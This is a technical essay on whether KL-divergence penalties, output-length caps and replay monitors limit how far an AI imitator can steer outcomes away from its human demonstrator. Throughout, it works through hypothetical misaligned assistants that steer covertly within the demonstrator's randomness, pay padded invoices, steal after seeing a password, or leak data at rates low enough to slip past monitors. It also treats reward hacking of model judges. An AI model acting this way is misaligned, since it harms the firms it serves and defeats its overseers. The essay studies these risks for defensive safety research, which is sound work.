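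The risk depends on where the reward comes from. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. But they warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when a learned reward model or another language model assigns the reward. In one run, a small model learned to exploit the language model that judged its mathematics, and its true performance collapsed.

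Their alternative penalises large gradients, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, where the score is likely to be wrong. It beat a KL penalty in their tests. However, it does not limit how far the model can move from any person's behaviour, so it cannot support an argument based on closeness to humans.

Other developers keep the penalty but make it weak. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for the weight β.

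If rewards range from 0 to 1, the optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of a fully rewarded run against an unrewarded one by e^(1/0.04), or about 72 billion. If only theft earned the reward and the reference model would steal once in a billion runs, the optimal policy would steal 98.6% of the time. Actual training would probably never discover a behaviour that rare, but the firm's protection would then come mostly from the rarity and little from the penalty.

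The way developers apply the penalty also matters. In the older algorithm PPO, the penalty is part of the reward at each token, so training counts the total over the response. The newer GRPO adds a KL estimate directly to the training loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents this as an advantage, because penalising the total may discourage long responses. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, recommend penalising the total.

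GRPO also trains on text from a slightly older version of the model, but its KL estimate omits the weights that would correct for this. As a result, training does not in general follow the gradient of the intended objective (*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, 2025). *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds the missing weights.

Even a strong, correctly computed penalty preserves the reference model's faults. For instance, if a verifier accepts some wrong answers, the optimal penalised policy has the same share of errors among its accepted answers as the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that this holds within each question. The overall share can still rise because training changes how much each question contributes to the total, and it rose by 5.7 percentage points in the paper's test environment. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization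 for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing the reward.

The KL term in a training recipe does not always refer to a model of humans. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, which minimises the final model's reverse KL from more than ten specialist models that were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* ends with a similar stage, whose teachers are the model's own earlier checkpoints. Staying close to such teachers keeps the final model near policies already optimised for reward.

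The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes divergence from the version of the model that generated the latest training data. This penalty helped stabilize training, which collapsed without it when rewards were sparse. But the reference version changes as the model trains, and because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, keeping each divergence small does not limit how far the model can move from its starting point.

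The same is true of clipping, which many recipes keep after dropping the penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set factor in one update. In *GLM-5* the factor is 1.28, and a hundred updates at that factor would multiply a probability by more than 50 billion.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that when the weight is zero, the objective makes no reference to the base model. The trained model may still end up close to the base model, but developers have to check. They have both sets of probabilities, so they can sample complete runs from the trained model and average the log-ratios to estimate its total reverse KL from the base model. For a safety argument about imitation, they would have to use a base model trained on human text, not a later checkpoint already changed by reinforcement learning. They would also need a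 separate argument that the base model does not overestimate how likely the human is to produce the runs that matter, because comparing two models cannot show this.

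## Divergence as bits of optimisation

It is hard to picture what an imitator could do with a budget of 10 or 20 nats. Some AI alignment researchers use bits of optimisation to measure how strongly an agent steers the world, and one definition of these bits is a KL divergence. Under that definition, a divergence budget limits how far an imitator can steer events away from what its demonstrator would have brought about.

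### How small a target the agent hits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed the basic measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. Then find the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have occurred with no agent aiming for it. The amount of optimisation is

log₂(1 / probability).

A one-in-a-million result therefore counts as 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because good outcomes can be extremely rare. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

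Alex Altair works through some small cases in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). If eight ranked states are equally likely, reaching the best one takes 3 bits and reaching the second best takes 2. The next table covers three coin tosses, where more heads is better.

| Heads | Chance of at least this many | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

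Each extra bit halves the probability of doing at least as well by chance. The count includes luck, so three fair coins that nobody has interfered with still average 0.82 bits. Altair expects the difference between two states to be more useful than the figure for a single state. For example, going from one head to three adds 2.81 bits.

### Comparing whole distributions

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, drops the ranking and compares two distributions over outcomes. One describes what happens with the agent, and the other, the reference, describes what would happen without it. The bits of optimisation are

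KL(outcomes with the agent ‖ outcomes under the reference),

with logarithms in base 2.

In Wentworth's example, a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone turns the box on its side, shakes it and sets it down, which leaves the marble equally likely to be in any of the four lowest slots. Each of those slots now has probability 1/4 instead of 1/16. The ratio is 4 wherever the marble lands, so the person has applied log₂ 4 = 2 bits of optimisation, compared with zero if nobody had touched the box.

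Because this measure doesn't rank outcomes, it also counts changes that nobody wanted. A faulty keyboard that turned every email into the same page of gibberish would score thousands of bits relative to a human writer. Shifting a bell curve by ten standard deviations scores 72 bits, although the outcomes are as spread out as before. Critics doubt that such a shift counts as optimisation. This matters little for a safety budget, because the KL divergence still limits the steering, even when most of the divergence comes from errors.

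The two measures give similar values for the office disaster. If the loss of the clients' money is ranked above every other outcome, as a thief might rank it, Yudkowsky's measure gives 29.9 bits in each run where the one-in-a-billion loss occurs and zero otherwise. The imitator that causes the loss 5.9% of the time therefore averages 1.76 bits on this measure, while its reverse KL is 1.44 bits, or 1 nat. The difference of 0.32 bits is the entropy of whether the loss happens. If the imitator always causes the loss, both measures give 29.9 bits.

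### Steering at a distance

Wentworth models the world around an agent as a series of layers. The first contains the agent's direct outputs, and each later layer depends on the one before it. Wentworth's theorem is that the number of bits of optimisation cannot rise from one layer to the next, so an agent cannot apply more bits to a distant outcome than to its own output. This is the data-processing inequality from the opening section, and it again assumes that only the agent differs between the two cases.

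Later random events usually remove some of the bits. Suppose a courier then carries the marble's box, and there is a 50% chance that a bump sends the marble to a random slot. Each of the four low slots now has probability 0.156, and each of the other twelve has probability 0.031. Only 0.45 of the original 2 bits remain.

The natural reference for an imitator is the demonstrator. If the imitator's trajectories diverge from the demonstrator's by K bits, the imitator can steer any later outcome by at most K bits, so it can guarantee an event only if the demonstrator brings it about with probability at least 2^−K.

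| Budget | Rarest event the imitator can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1.44 bits (1 nat) | 37% under the demonstrator |
| 10 bits (6.9 nats) | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 bits (13.9 nats) | 1 in a million |
| 30 bits (20.8 nats) | 1 in a billion |

Because KL divergence is an average, an imitator that accepts some failures can aim at rarer events. Hitting a one-in-a-million target half the time takes only about 9 bits.

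### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n draws from the demonstrator, offers a concrete picture of what a given budget can buy. To calculate the divergence, give every possible output a rank u between 0 and 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Its probability density is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

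∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The ratio is largest at the top rank, where it equals n, so the max-divergence is ln n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same output rarely turns up twice among the draws. If no output has a probability above one in a trillion, the error for n = 1,000 draws is at most two millionths of a nat.

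*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives matching bounds for forward KL and for Rényi divergences. All figures below are in nats.

| n | Reverse KL | Rényi, order 2 | Max-divergence | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.11 | 2.77 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.22 | 6.91 | 992 |

The reverse KL is 2.65 bits for n = 16 and 8.52 bits for n = 1,000. Forward KL is much larger because best-of-n almost never keeps an output that scores badly. Suppose the human phones a client to confirm a payment in 1% of runs, and the score ranks those runs below all others. The best of 16 runs includes a call only if all 16 do, which has probability 10⁻³².

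If the score favours theft, choosing the best of 16 runs raises the chance of theft from one in a billion to 16 in a billion, and choosing the best of 1,000 raises it to one in a million. Someone who knew only the reverse KL would have to allow for a chance of theft as high as 10.5% in the first case and 31.5% in the second, in case all the divergence came from making theft more likely.

A small divergence can be enough for a useful improvement. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n draws beats a fresh single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 1,000. If the firm only wants emails that are usually better than the human's typical email, most of the gain comes within the first 2 nats.

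A budget of K nats corresponds to picking the best of n ≈ e^(K+1) samples when n is large. The teacher that learned to stay silent had a budget of 20 nats, the same divergence as picking the best of about 1.3 billion conversations.

### A few lines of code

A reader of Wentworth's theorem objected that an agent could change the whole world while applying few bits of optimisation. For example, the agent could send a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligent AI, which then reshapes the world. The agent would have applied few bits because the lines are short enough that the chance of producing them at random isn't extraordinarily small.

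Wentworth agreed, but replied that the sender would need more bits to choose a specific goal for the new AI. Suppose the shortest such program is 1,000 bits long and the reference is random typing. With 1,000 bits, the sender gets whatever goal that program has. Selecting one goal out of a million would take another 20 bits. The theorem still holds, because random typing would start the same AI with probability 2^−1,000.

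The reply answers the worry that a weak agent could force its own detailed plan on the world. It offers much less reassurance about disasters, because bits measure how specific an outcome is, not how bad it is. Yudkowsky's essay describes a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it takes one bit. In the office, if the human has a one-in-a-million chance of sending the bank a birthday card and the same chance of emptying the client accounts, guaranteeing either outcome takes 20 bits.

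*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) considers building the stakes into the measure. It replaces the share of probability on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved with the share of expected utility that comes from them, where utility is measured from the worst possible outcome. The score then depends on the worst outcome, so adding a terrible outcome with zero probability changes it. The article ends without a satisfactory measure.

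*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also gives reason to think that a powerful AI with a carelessly chosen goal would be dangerous whatever the goal was. It models an agent that maximises a proxy for what people want. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits goes into specifying the proxy. A sender with few bits to spare would then be unable to aim for a good future, but would need no extra bits to get a bad one. The paper also proves that even a roughly specified proxy can bring an improvement if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A budget on the office assistant does not limit the capabilities of an AI that the assistant starts, because it covers only the assistant's own actions.

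The protection therefore depends on how unlikely the demonstrator is to launch such a system. Suppose the human has a one in 100,000 chance of installing a hostile program from an email attachment by mistake. An imitator could guarantee the installation with 11.5 nats of divergence. If the program did not exist yet and the human had a 2^−1,000 chance of writing it, the imitator would need 693 nats to guarantee writing it. With a budget of 20 nats, the imitator could install the existing program in every run but could write the new one in at most 2.9% of runs. As more dangerous software becomes available to download, the same budget protects less.

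### What the agent has seen

Observation can greatly increase an agent's control over outcomes. In the simplest case, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent picks a bit, and the outcome is whether the two match. An agent that can't see the hidden bit can't change the odds. If it sees the bit, it can choose the outcome, so one bit of observation gives it one bit of control.

Wentworth conjectured that this exchange rate was the best possible, but then found a counterexample with the help of other people's suggestions. Control here means the number of different outcomes an agent can select between, expressed in bits. More exactly, it is how much an onlooker could learn about the agent's randomly assigned goal from the outcome alone.

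An agent might face a channel that carries a million-bit message if the agent first enters a random 50-bit password, and outputs zero if the password is wrong. An agent that has to guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so on average it controls less than a billionth of a bit. An agent that has seen the password controls all million bits, so observing 50 bits has increased its control by almost a million bits.

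This is consistent with an older result about entropy. Touchette and Lloyd prove in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that information. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and an agent without the password already gets a very predictable outcome, zero. The password lets the agent choose which predictable outcome occurs, and entropy doesn't depend on which one it is.

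A later theorem by Wentworth counts only what the observations contribute. It compares the agent with a blind double that takes each action as often as the agent does, but independently of the observations. The KL divergence between their outcomes is at most the mutual information between the agent's actions and observations, the number of bits that either reveals about the other. If the agent always sends the same message, its actions reveal only the 50 bits of the password. Its blind double gets that message through with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so the divergence is exactly 50 bits. The theorem leaves out the other million bits, which come from the choice of message.

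The example relies on a password lock that somebody built, and most of nature has no such locks. But an office assistant works almost entirely with systems protected by locks such as bank logins, approval codes and signing keys.

A budget calculated without conditioning on what the assistant has seen can miss large divergences. Suppose the human gives each new document a random 50-bit reference number. The assistant has seen the password to the payment system, which also changes at random for each document, and uses it as the reference number. If we compare only the typed numbers, both have the same distribution and the divergence is zero. But given the history, the human would type that password with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and the assistant types it every time, so the true divergence is 50 bits per document. The chain rule for trajectories counts these bits correctly because it conditions each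 action on everything that came before.

Averaging over runs can hide a large divergence in rare runs, even when the calculation includes the observations. Suppose a supplier's email reveals the password to the client accounts in one run out of 1,024. The human can't empty the accounts without the password, and would do so with a probability of about one in a million after seeing it. The human's overall chance of theft is therefore roughly one in a billion. An assistant that copies the human in ordinary runs, but always steals after seeing the password, diverges from the human by 20 bits in those runs. Averaged over all runs, the divergence is only 0.02 bits, or 0.014 nats.

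A designer could instead limit the remaining divergence after every history. Under a limit of 1 nat from the moment the password appears, the assistant could steal in at most 9.5% of the runs with a leak. That is still far too high, because the leak has already raised the human's own probability of theft from one in a billion to one in a million. Changing the password would protect the firm better.

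If the human uses a password every day, the imitator can use it too without any divergence. It needs divergence only to change what it does with that access. Suppose a harmful payment instruction has a one-in-a-million chance of being the human's next instruction. Guaranteeing that instruction takes 20 bits if the imitator has routine access, but 70 bits if the human would first have to guess a 50-bit password. A 30-bit budget therefore allows the imitator to guarantee the instruction in the first case but not in the second. The firm has to recalculate its budget whenever it gives the human or the imitator new access.

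### What counts as no optimisation

Every count of bits depends on the reference distribution. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that the meaning of "a million random tries" in Yudkowsky's measure is unclear. Altair accepts that the question does not always have a clear, objective answer, and notes that an outcome becomes less surprising as the observer assumes more about the system. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant argued that finding the right default distribution is essentially the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the number of bits depends on the surroundings as well as the agent.

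Readers of Wentworth's theorem had the same difficulty with the example of a video game that accepts 10,000 on–off inputs per second. Over an hour, a player sends 36 million bits. If the reference sets every input at random, the player can't apply more than 36 million bits of optimisation to anything in the game. But an untouched keyboard sends no keystrokes, and if that is the reference, a single keystroke makes the divergence infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

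The same happens with an email. Suppose the assistant always answers a certain letter with one particular reply of 100 characters.

| Reference | Bits of optimisation |
|---|---|
| Random typing on 27 keys | 475 |
| Nobody at the desk | infinite |
| A human who sends that exact reply one time in 1,000 | 10 |
| An identical assistant | 0 |

Divergence is measured from the demonstrator, so the human's own steering does not count against the imitator's budget. A perfect copy of a bridge engineer has zero bits of divergence from the engineer, yet it can design a bridge that random typing would practically never produce. An imitator with a very small budget can therefore still be a useful assistant. The budget also does not limit harm that the human would have done anyway.

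The choice of demonstrator matters as much as the size of the budget. The firm's careful bookkeeper might empty the client accounts once in a billion runs, so an assistant that is certain to empty them must diverge from the bookkeeper by at least 20.7 nats. A model trained on text from millions of people imitates a much more varied demonstrator. If one person in a million would empty the accounts at every opportunity, an assistant can behave like that person in every run with at most 13.8 nats of divergence from the model.

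## How the demonstrator's randomness leaves room for hidden steering

A human often has several acceptable options, and the record of their work shows which one they chose but rarely why. An imitator can choose each option exactly as often as the human does and still decide for its own reasons when to choose it. An outsider comparing the two would then measure no divergence, even though the imitator is steering.

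### The same totals from different choices

The human in the office pays 10% of large invoices immediately and holds the rest for review. Suppose one in ten of these invoices includes charges for work nobody did, and only a review would uncover this. The human cannot recognise the padded invoices in advance, so they immediately pay 10% of the padded ones and 10% of the others. The assistant has learned to recognise the padded invoices, and it pays all of them immediately and holds the rest.

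| Share of all invoices | Human | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Padded, paid at once | 1% | 10% |
| Padded, held | 9% | 0% |
| Honest, paid at once | 9% | 0% |
| Honest, held | 81% | 90% |

An auditor who counts immediate payments gets 10% for both. But ten times as many padded invoices now escape review.

Someone who could tell the two kinds of invoice apart would measure a large divergence. On a padded invoice, the assistant always does what the human does one time in ten, which gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. On an honest invoice, it always does what the human does nine times in ten, which gives ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. The average is 0.325 nats per invoice.

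### Splitting the divergence in two

Let S be the information that the outsider lacks, such as whether an invoice is padded. Write P(a | s) for the probability that the imitator takes action a when S has the value s, P(a) for the average of this over S, and Q(a) for the demonstrator's probability. The demonstrator ignores S. The reverse KL given S, averaged over S, is

Σ P(s) Σ P(a | s) ln [P(a | s) / Q(a)].

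Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by P(a) splits it into

ln [P(a | s) / P(a)] + ln [P(a) / Q(a)].

The average of the first part is the mutual information between S and the action. The second part doesn't involve S, so its average is the ordinary reverse KL between P and Q. Therefore

average KL given S = mutual information between S and the action + KL that an outsider sees.

*Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) gives a closely related inequality under its traditional name, the golden formula. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) derives the relation for agents that incur a KL penalty for departing from a default policy without access to S. Neither term can be negative, so the penalty also limits how much the agent's actions depend on S. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends this to default policies with access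 to part of the agent's information.

When the outsider's KL is zero, only the mutual information remains. It equals the entropy of the imitator's actions minus whatever entropy they still have once S is known, so it cannot exceed the entropy of the actions. The imitator's actions now have the same distribution as the demonstrator's, and so

hidden steering ≤ entropy of the demonstrator's choice.

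The assistant reaches this ceiling, because the entropy of the human's choice about an invoice is also 0.325 nats.

An outside KL of zero still gives protection. If it covers whole trajectories and nothing else in the world depends on S, every consequence is exactly as likely as it would be under the human. Hidden steering matters when S is linked to the harm, for example when S identifies the invoices that cheat the firm, or when an accomplice knows what to look for in the assistant's emails.

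The same amount of steering can also do good. An assistant that immediately paid only the 10% of invoices least likely to contain padding would have the same mutual information of 0.325 nats, and every padded invoice would go to review.

Who can detect the steering depends on where S is. The padding is visible in the invoice, which is part of the history, so comparing the two policies on each full history would expose the assistant. The same is true of the password that an assistant typed as a reference number. But S could be a secret key in the software that draws the assistant's random numbers. The network's probabilities would then match the human's on every history, and the steering would happen only when the software picked an action.

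### How much room a task leaves

Some tasks leave no room for hidden steering. If every box on a form has one right answer and the human always gives it, the human's entropy is zero and any departure by the imitator makes the reverse KL infinite. If the human instead makes a particular slip in one box out of a thousand, the entropy is about 0.011 bits per box, or 11 bits over a thousand boxes.

Suppose instead that the human closes each email with one of eight equally likely phrases. An assistant could choose its phrase according to S while still using each one an eighth of the time. This leaves log₂ 8 = 3 bits of room for hidden steering per email. Over ten emails, the assistant's phrases could match the sequence of hidden values every time, with no divergence that an outsider could see, whereas the human's would match it by chance about once in a billion attempts.

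Long texts leave far more room. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score 925 stories that people had posted on Reddit. The average log-loss was 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. Log-loss was lower for children's stories and higher for modern poetry. Because log-loss is entropy plus the model's divergence from the writers, these figures are upper estimates of the entropy.

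| Choice | Room for hidden steering |
|---|---|
| Form with one right answer per box | 0 bits |
| Whether to pay an invoice at once | 0.47 bits |
| One of eight equally likely phrases | 3 bits |
| 100 tokens of fiction | about 370 bits |
| 1,000 tokens of fiction | about 3,700 bits |

The room grows with the horizon because the entropy of a trajectory is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each conditioned on the history before it. The stock trader, whose trades looked like coin tosses, had one bit of room per trade and a million bits in all. The office assistant writes about 199 million tokens a year. If those tokens were as unpredictable as the Reddit stories, the room would be over 700 million bits. Tool calls are surely more predictable than fiction, but even a hundredth of that would be large.

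Within one document, the room for steering may grow more slowly than the text does. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well language models predict each character as they see more of the preceding text. On web pages and Wikipedia articles, the uncertainty per character was still falling after about 10,000 characters, so a second page adds a little less room than the first. For poems, the uncertainty seemed to level off.

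Entropy counts every free choice, including choices between synonyms. A choice between synonyms could carry a message to an accomplice as well as any other choice. But if an imitator wants a particular outcome, such as payment of a padded invoice, most wording makes no difference, so the useful room is much smaller than the ceiling.

Further training usually reduces the room for hidden steering. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, calculated how many equally likely next tokens would give the same entropy as a model's actual choices. Training a model to be a helpful and safe assistant cut this number by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a response, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, which reduces the room from 3.6 to 0.26 bits per token.

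But a model this predictable is no longer close to a human whose choices vary. If the human chose evenly among 12 openings, the trained model's reverse KL from the human would be at least 3.3 bits for the opening alone. A designer who wants both little room for hidden steering and a small divergence needs a predictable demonstrator.

### Watermarks as evidence

Text watermarks are a harmless demonstration that this room exists in practice. A language model normally uses random numbers to pick each token. A watermarking system uses numbers that depend on a secret key, and anyone with the key can later test whether a text fits those numbers. In a distribution-preserving watermark, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over possible keys. Here S is the key, and the mutual information between the key and the text makes detection possible.

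In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. They sent some users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one, and analysed about 20 million responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, raters who saw both versions side by side had no significant preference on any of five measures of quality.

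User ratings can miss small changes, so a proof that the watermark doesn't change the distribution of a single response is stronger evidence. The tested version does reduce the variety among responses, so an outsider who compared many of them might notice a difference. Stricter versions preserve the joint distribution of several responses but can make the watermark harder to detect.

Two results from late 2026 show that whether an observer can detect a watermark depends on what the observer knows. *PIVOT* (2026) presents a watermark that carries a message of several bits and proves that the distribution of the text is exactly the same whatever the message, so an observer who knew the message but lacked the key would still see ordinary text. *SimpleMark* (2026) proves that if the distribution also stays the same for every value of the key, the watermark can carry no information. This follows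 from the identity, since the KL given S is then zero and so is the mutual information.

The signal also disappears when the model's output can barely vary. Dathathri and colleagues report that their watermark works less well when the model gives almost the same response every time. *TTMark* (2026) finds that the entropy of the next token limits detection in existing distribution-preserving methods. It gets a stronger signal from predictable text by marking pairs of neighbouring tokens, which can vary even where a single token can't.

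An agent's actions can carry a watermark, just as its words can. In *TRACE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) watermark an agent's choice among the available actions without changing the probability of any action. They prove that the expected signal from each decision is at least half the decision's entropy, and that a decision with only one possible outcome adds nothing. In simulated household tasks with 23 to 25 decisions each, and in tasks that require software tools, the watermarked agent succeeded as often as the unwatermarked one. A rival watermark that favoured some actions over others lowered the success rate by up to 8.1 percentage points. The signal was strongest over long trajectories, as expected if the room for hidden steering accumulates with the horizon.

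Watermarks use only a small part of the available entropy. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) put the best watermarks at about one bit for every 128 bits of entropy. They add that hidden messages in general can carry nearly as many bits as the full entropy, but never more. A determined adversary could therefore realistically approach that limit. But developers add watermarks deliberately, so their success isn't evidence that a model would steer this way on its own.

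### Randomness from outside

A designer can leave less room for hidden steering by having someone other than the assistant supply the random numbers. This doesn't make the assistant's behaviour more predictable to the people who deal with it. The numbers usually come from a seed, a short number from which a computer generates all the rest. Given the seed, an honest system can produce only one token at each position, so a trusted computer can later repeat the calculation and compare the results.

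Rinberg and colleagues designed such a check against an attacker who has taken over the computers that run a model and wants to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the model, inside ordinary responses. A trusted server replays a random sample of the responses with the recorded seeds. In their test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information an attacker could send undetected by more than 99.5%, so an attack that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days.

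Some room for steering remains because computers do not repeat these calculations exactly. Tiny rounding differences can tip a close choice between two tokens. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched on replay, and that the others typically had only two or three plausible alternatives. If 2% of tokens allow a choice between two, the room for steering is about 0.02 bits per token, compared with 3.7 bits for the Reddit stories. Karvonen and colleagues contrast replaying the calculations with tests that check only whether outputs have the right distribution. A system that steers within the distribution would pass those tests.

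The remaining mismatches make it hard to decide when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest responses from four models and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of them. They built a monitor that combines evidence across responses and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It caught attackers who did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model.

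Attackers who knew the seed did better. The monitor detected them on one model at 0.026 bits per token, but on another it failed to detect them at 0.030 bits per token over 250 responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that limiting leaks to such rates could slow the theft of a whole model enough to matter but would not protect small secrets. At 0.030 bits per token, the office assistant's yearly output could carry about 6 million bits, and a bank password takes fewer than a hundred.

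Replay also cannot detect steering that the network itself has learned, which matters more for imitators. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme offers no defence if the model itself is meant to reveal its weights. Similarly, if the network has learned to pay padded invoices at once, the trusted copy will pay them too, and every token will match. Replay shows only that the software followed the network's probabilities, so someone must separately compare those probabilities with the demonstrator's on each full history. With both checks in place, S cannot enter through the network or the random numbers, except to the small extent that rounding allows.

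Developers can carry out the second check only if the demonstrator is another model, since nobody knows a human's probabilities.

### Free choices among correct solutions

Hidden steering is also possible when developers judge an AI only by the quality of its work, as Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute discuss in *Unexploitable search* (2025). A programming task or a request for research advice usually has many good answers, so an AI with a hidden aim could pick the ones that serve that aim. For example, it could give sound advice on which experiments to run but never mention a problem the researchers have overlooked.

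The AI could use its free choices to pursue a secret reward or to send information. Blocking the sending of information would roughly block the pursuit of a secret reward too, since an AI whose choices can carry little information would have difficulty optimising anything with them.

The ideal remedy is for the AI to choose at random among equally good answers, whatever it may privately know or want. A common way to encourage randomness is to reward entropy during training, but Pfau and Irving expect training to fall short of the ideal. The AI can then raise its entropy by varying variable names in its code while still controlling the choices that matter. Another standard technique accepts only answers that pass a random test with k yes-or-no parts. An answer passes by luck about once in 2^k attempts, and k might have to be in the thousands.

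Their alternative is a game between two AIs, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers as evil.
2. Alice answers the question without seeing the rule.
3. If the rule does not label Alice's answer as evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only by producing an answer that scores about as well and escapes the label.

If Alice favours any particular kind of answer, Bob can choose a rule that catches it. If Alice has unlimited computing power and every answer is either right or wrong, her best strategy is to choose among all the right ones with equal probability. Pfau and Irving also assume that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score. Under these assumptions, at least half of Alice's answers are good.

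A critic in the discussion objected that half is far too low. Bob could also choose rules that label good answers as evil, so the game might push an already well-behaved AI into giving bad answers half the time. The reply was that good answers should greatly outnumber bad ones in the ideal case, and that the game is mainly meant to stop an AI from pursuing the same hidden aim across many answers. If a plan needed flaws in 20 answers, and each answer independently had a half chance of containing its flaw, the plan would succeed about once in a million attempts. This offers some reassurance, but only if no single answer can do great harm.

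The critic preferred a KL penalty. A human would take over from the AI partway through a task and continue it as well and as safely as possible. A second model would learn to imitate these continuations, and training would penalise the AI for diverging from that model. The penalty applies to each full history, so it also limits steering by anything in that history. The objection was that this needs a steady supply of human work and may hold back a system more capable than the people it learns from. Nobody in the discussion offered an experiment comparing the two proposals.

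### An imitator with no hidden aim

Entropy measures how much steering could go unseen, but an ordinary imitator may not steer at all. If it samples its actions with ordinary random numbers and its probabilities match the human's on every history, the mutual information between its actions and any S is zero.

Imitation training also works against hidden steering when the relevant information is in the records. Suppose an assistant pays half of padded invoices at once, but only 5.6% of honest ones, which keeps the overall rate at 10%. An auditor who counts payments would see nothing wrong. But the human treats both kinds alike, so this assistant's log-loss is about 0.05 nats per invoice higher than an exact copy's. Over a thousand recorded invoices the gap grows to about 50 nats, so training would strongly favour the exact copy.

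This argument fails if no padded invoice ever reached the human. It also does not cover an assistant that developers later train for reward, because one that earned a commission from certain suppliers would have a reason to find out which invoices to favour. Nor does it cover an intruder who changes the software that draws the random numbers, since that software is not part of what the network learned.

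## Limiting how many bits the system may output

Unlike every budget measured from the demonstrator, a cap on the length of the system's output requires no knowledge of what the demonstrator would do. If the firm lets its assistant send only ten bits, it can compare the assistant with ten coin tosses instead of with a model of the human.

### Doubling with every bit

A system that must send exactly n bits chooses among 2^n possible messages. Suppose the disaster follows message m with probability e(m). If coin tosses picked the message, each message would have probability 2^−n, and the disaster would have probability

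r = 2^−n × Σ e(m).

The system picks message m with some probability P(m), which can't exceed 1. Its probability of causing the disaster is therefore

p = Σ P(m) e(m) ≤ Σ e(m) = 2^n × r.

An n-bit message thus has a max-divergence of at most n bits from a random one. This bound holds whatever the system has observed, because it holds in each possible state of the world and averaging over those states preserves it.

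The table applies it to an outcome that a random message would cause once in a billion times.

| Bits | Largest factor | Largest probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | no limit |

The limit disappears at 30 bits, or about four typed characters at eight bits each. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries up to 16.6 bits, so the limit is gone after the second token.

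The count has to include everything an outsider can observe. A yes-or-no answer that might arrive in any of 1,024 distinguishable seconds carries 11 bits, and if the system may also stay silent, silence adds one more possible message.

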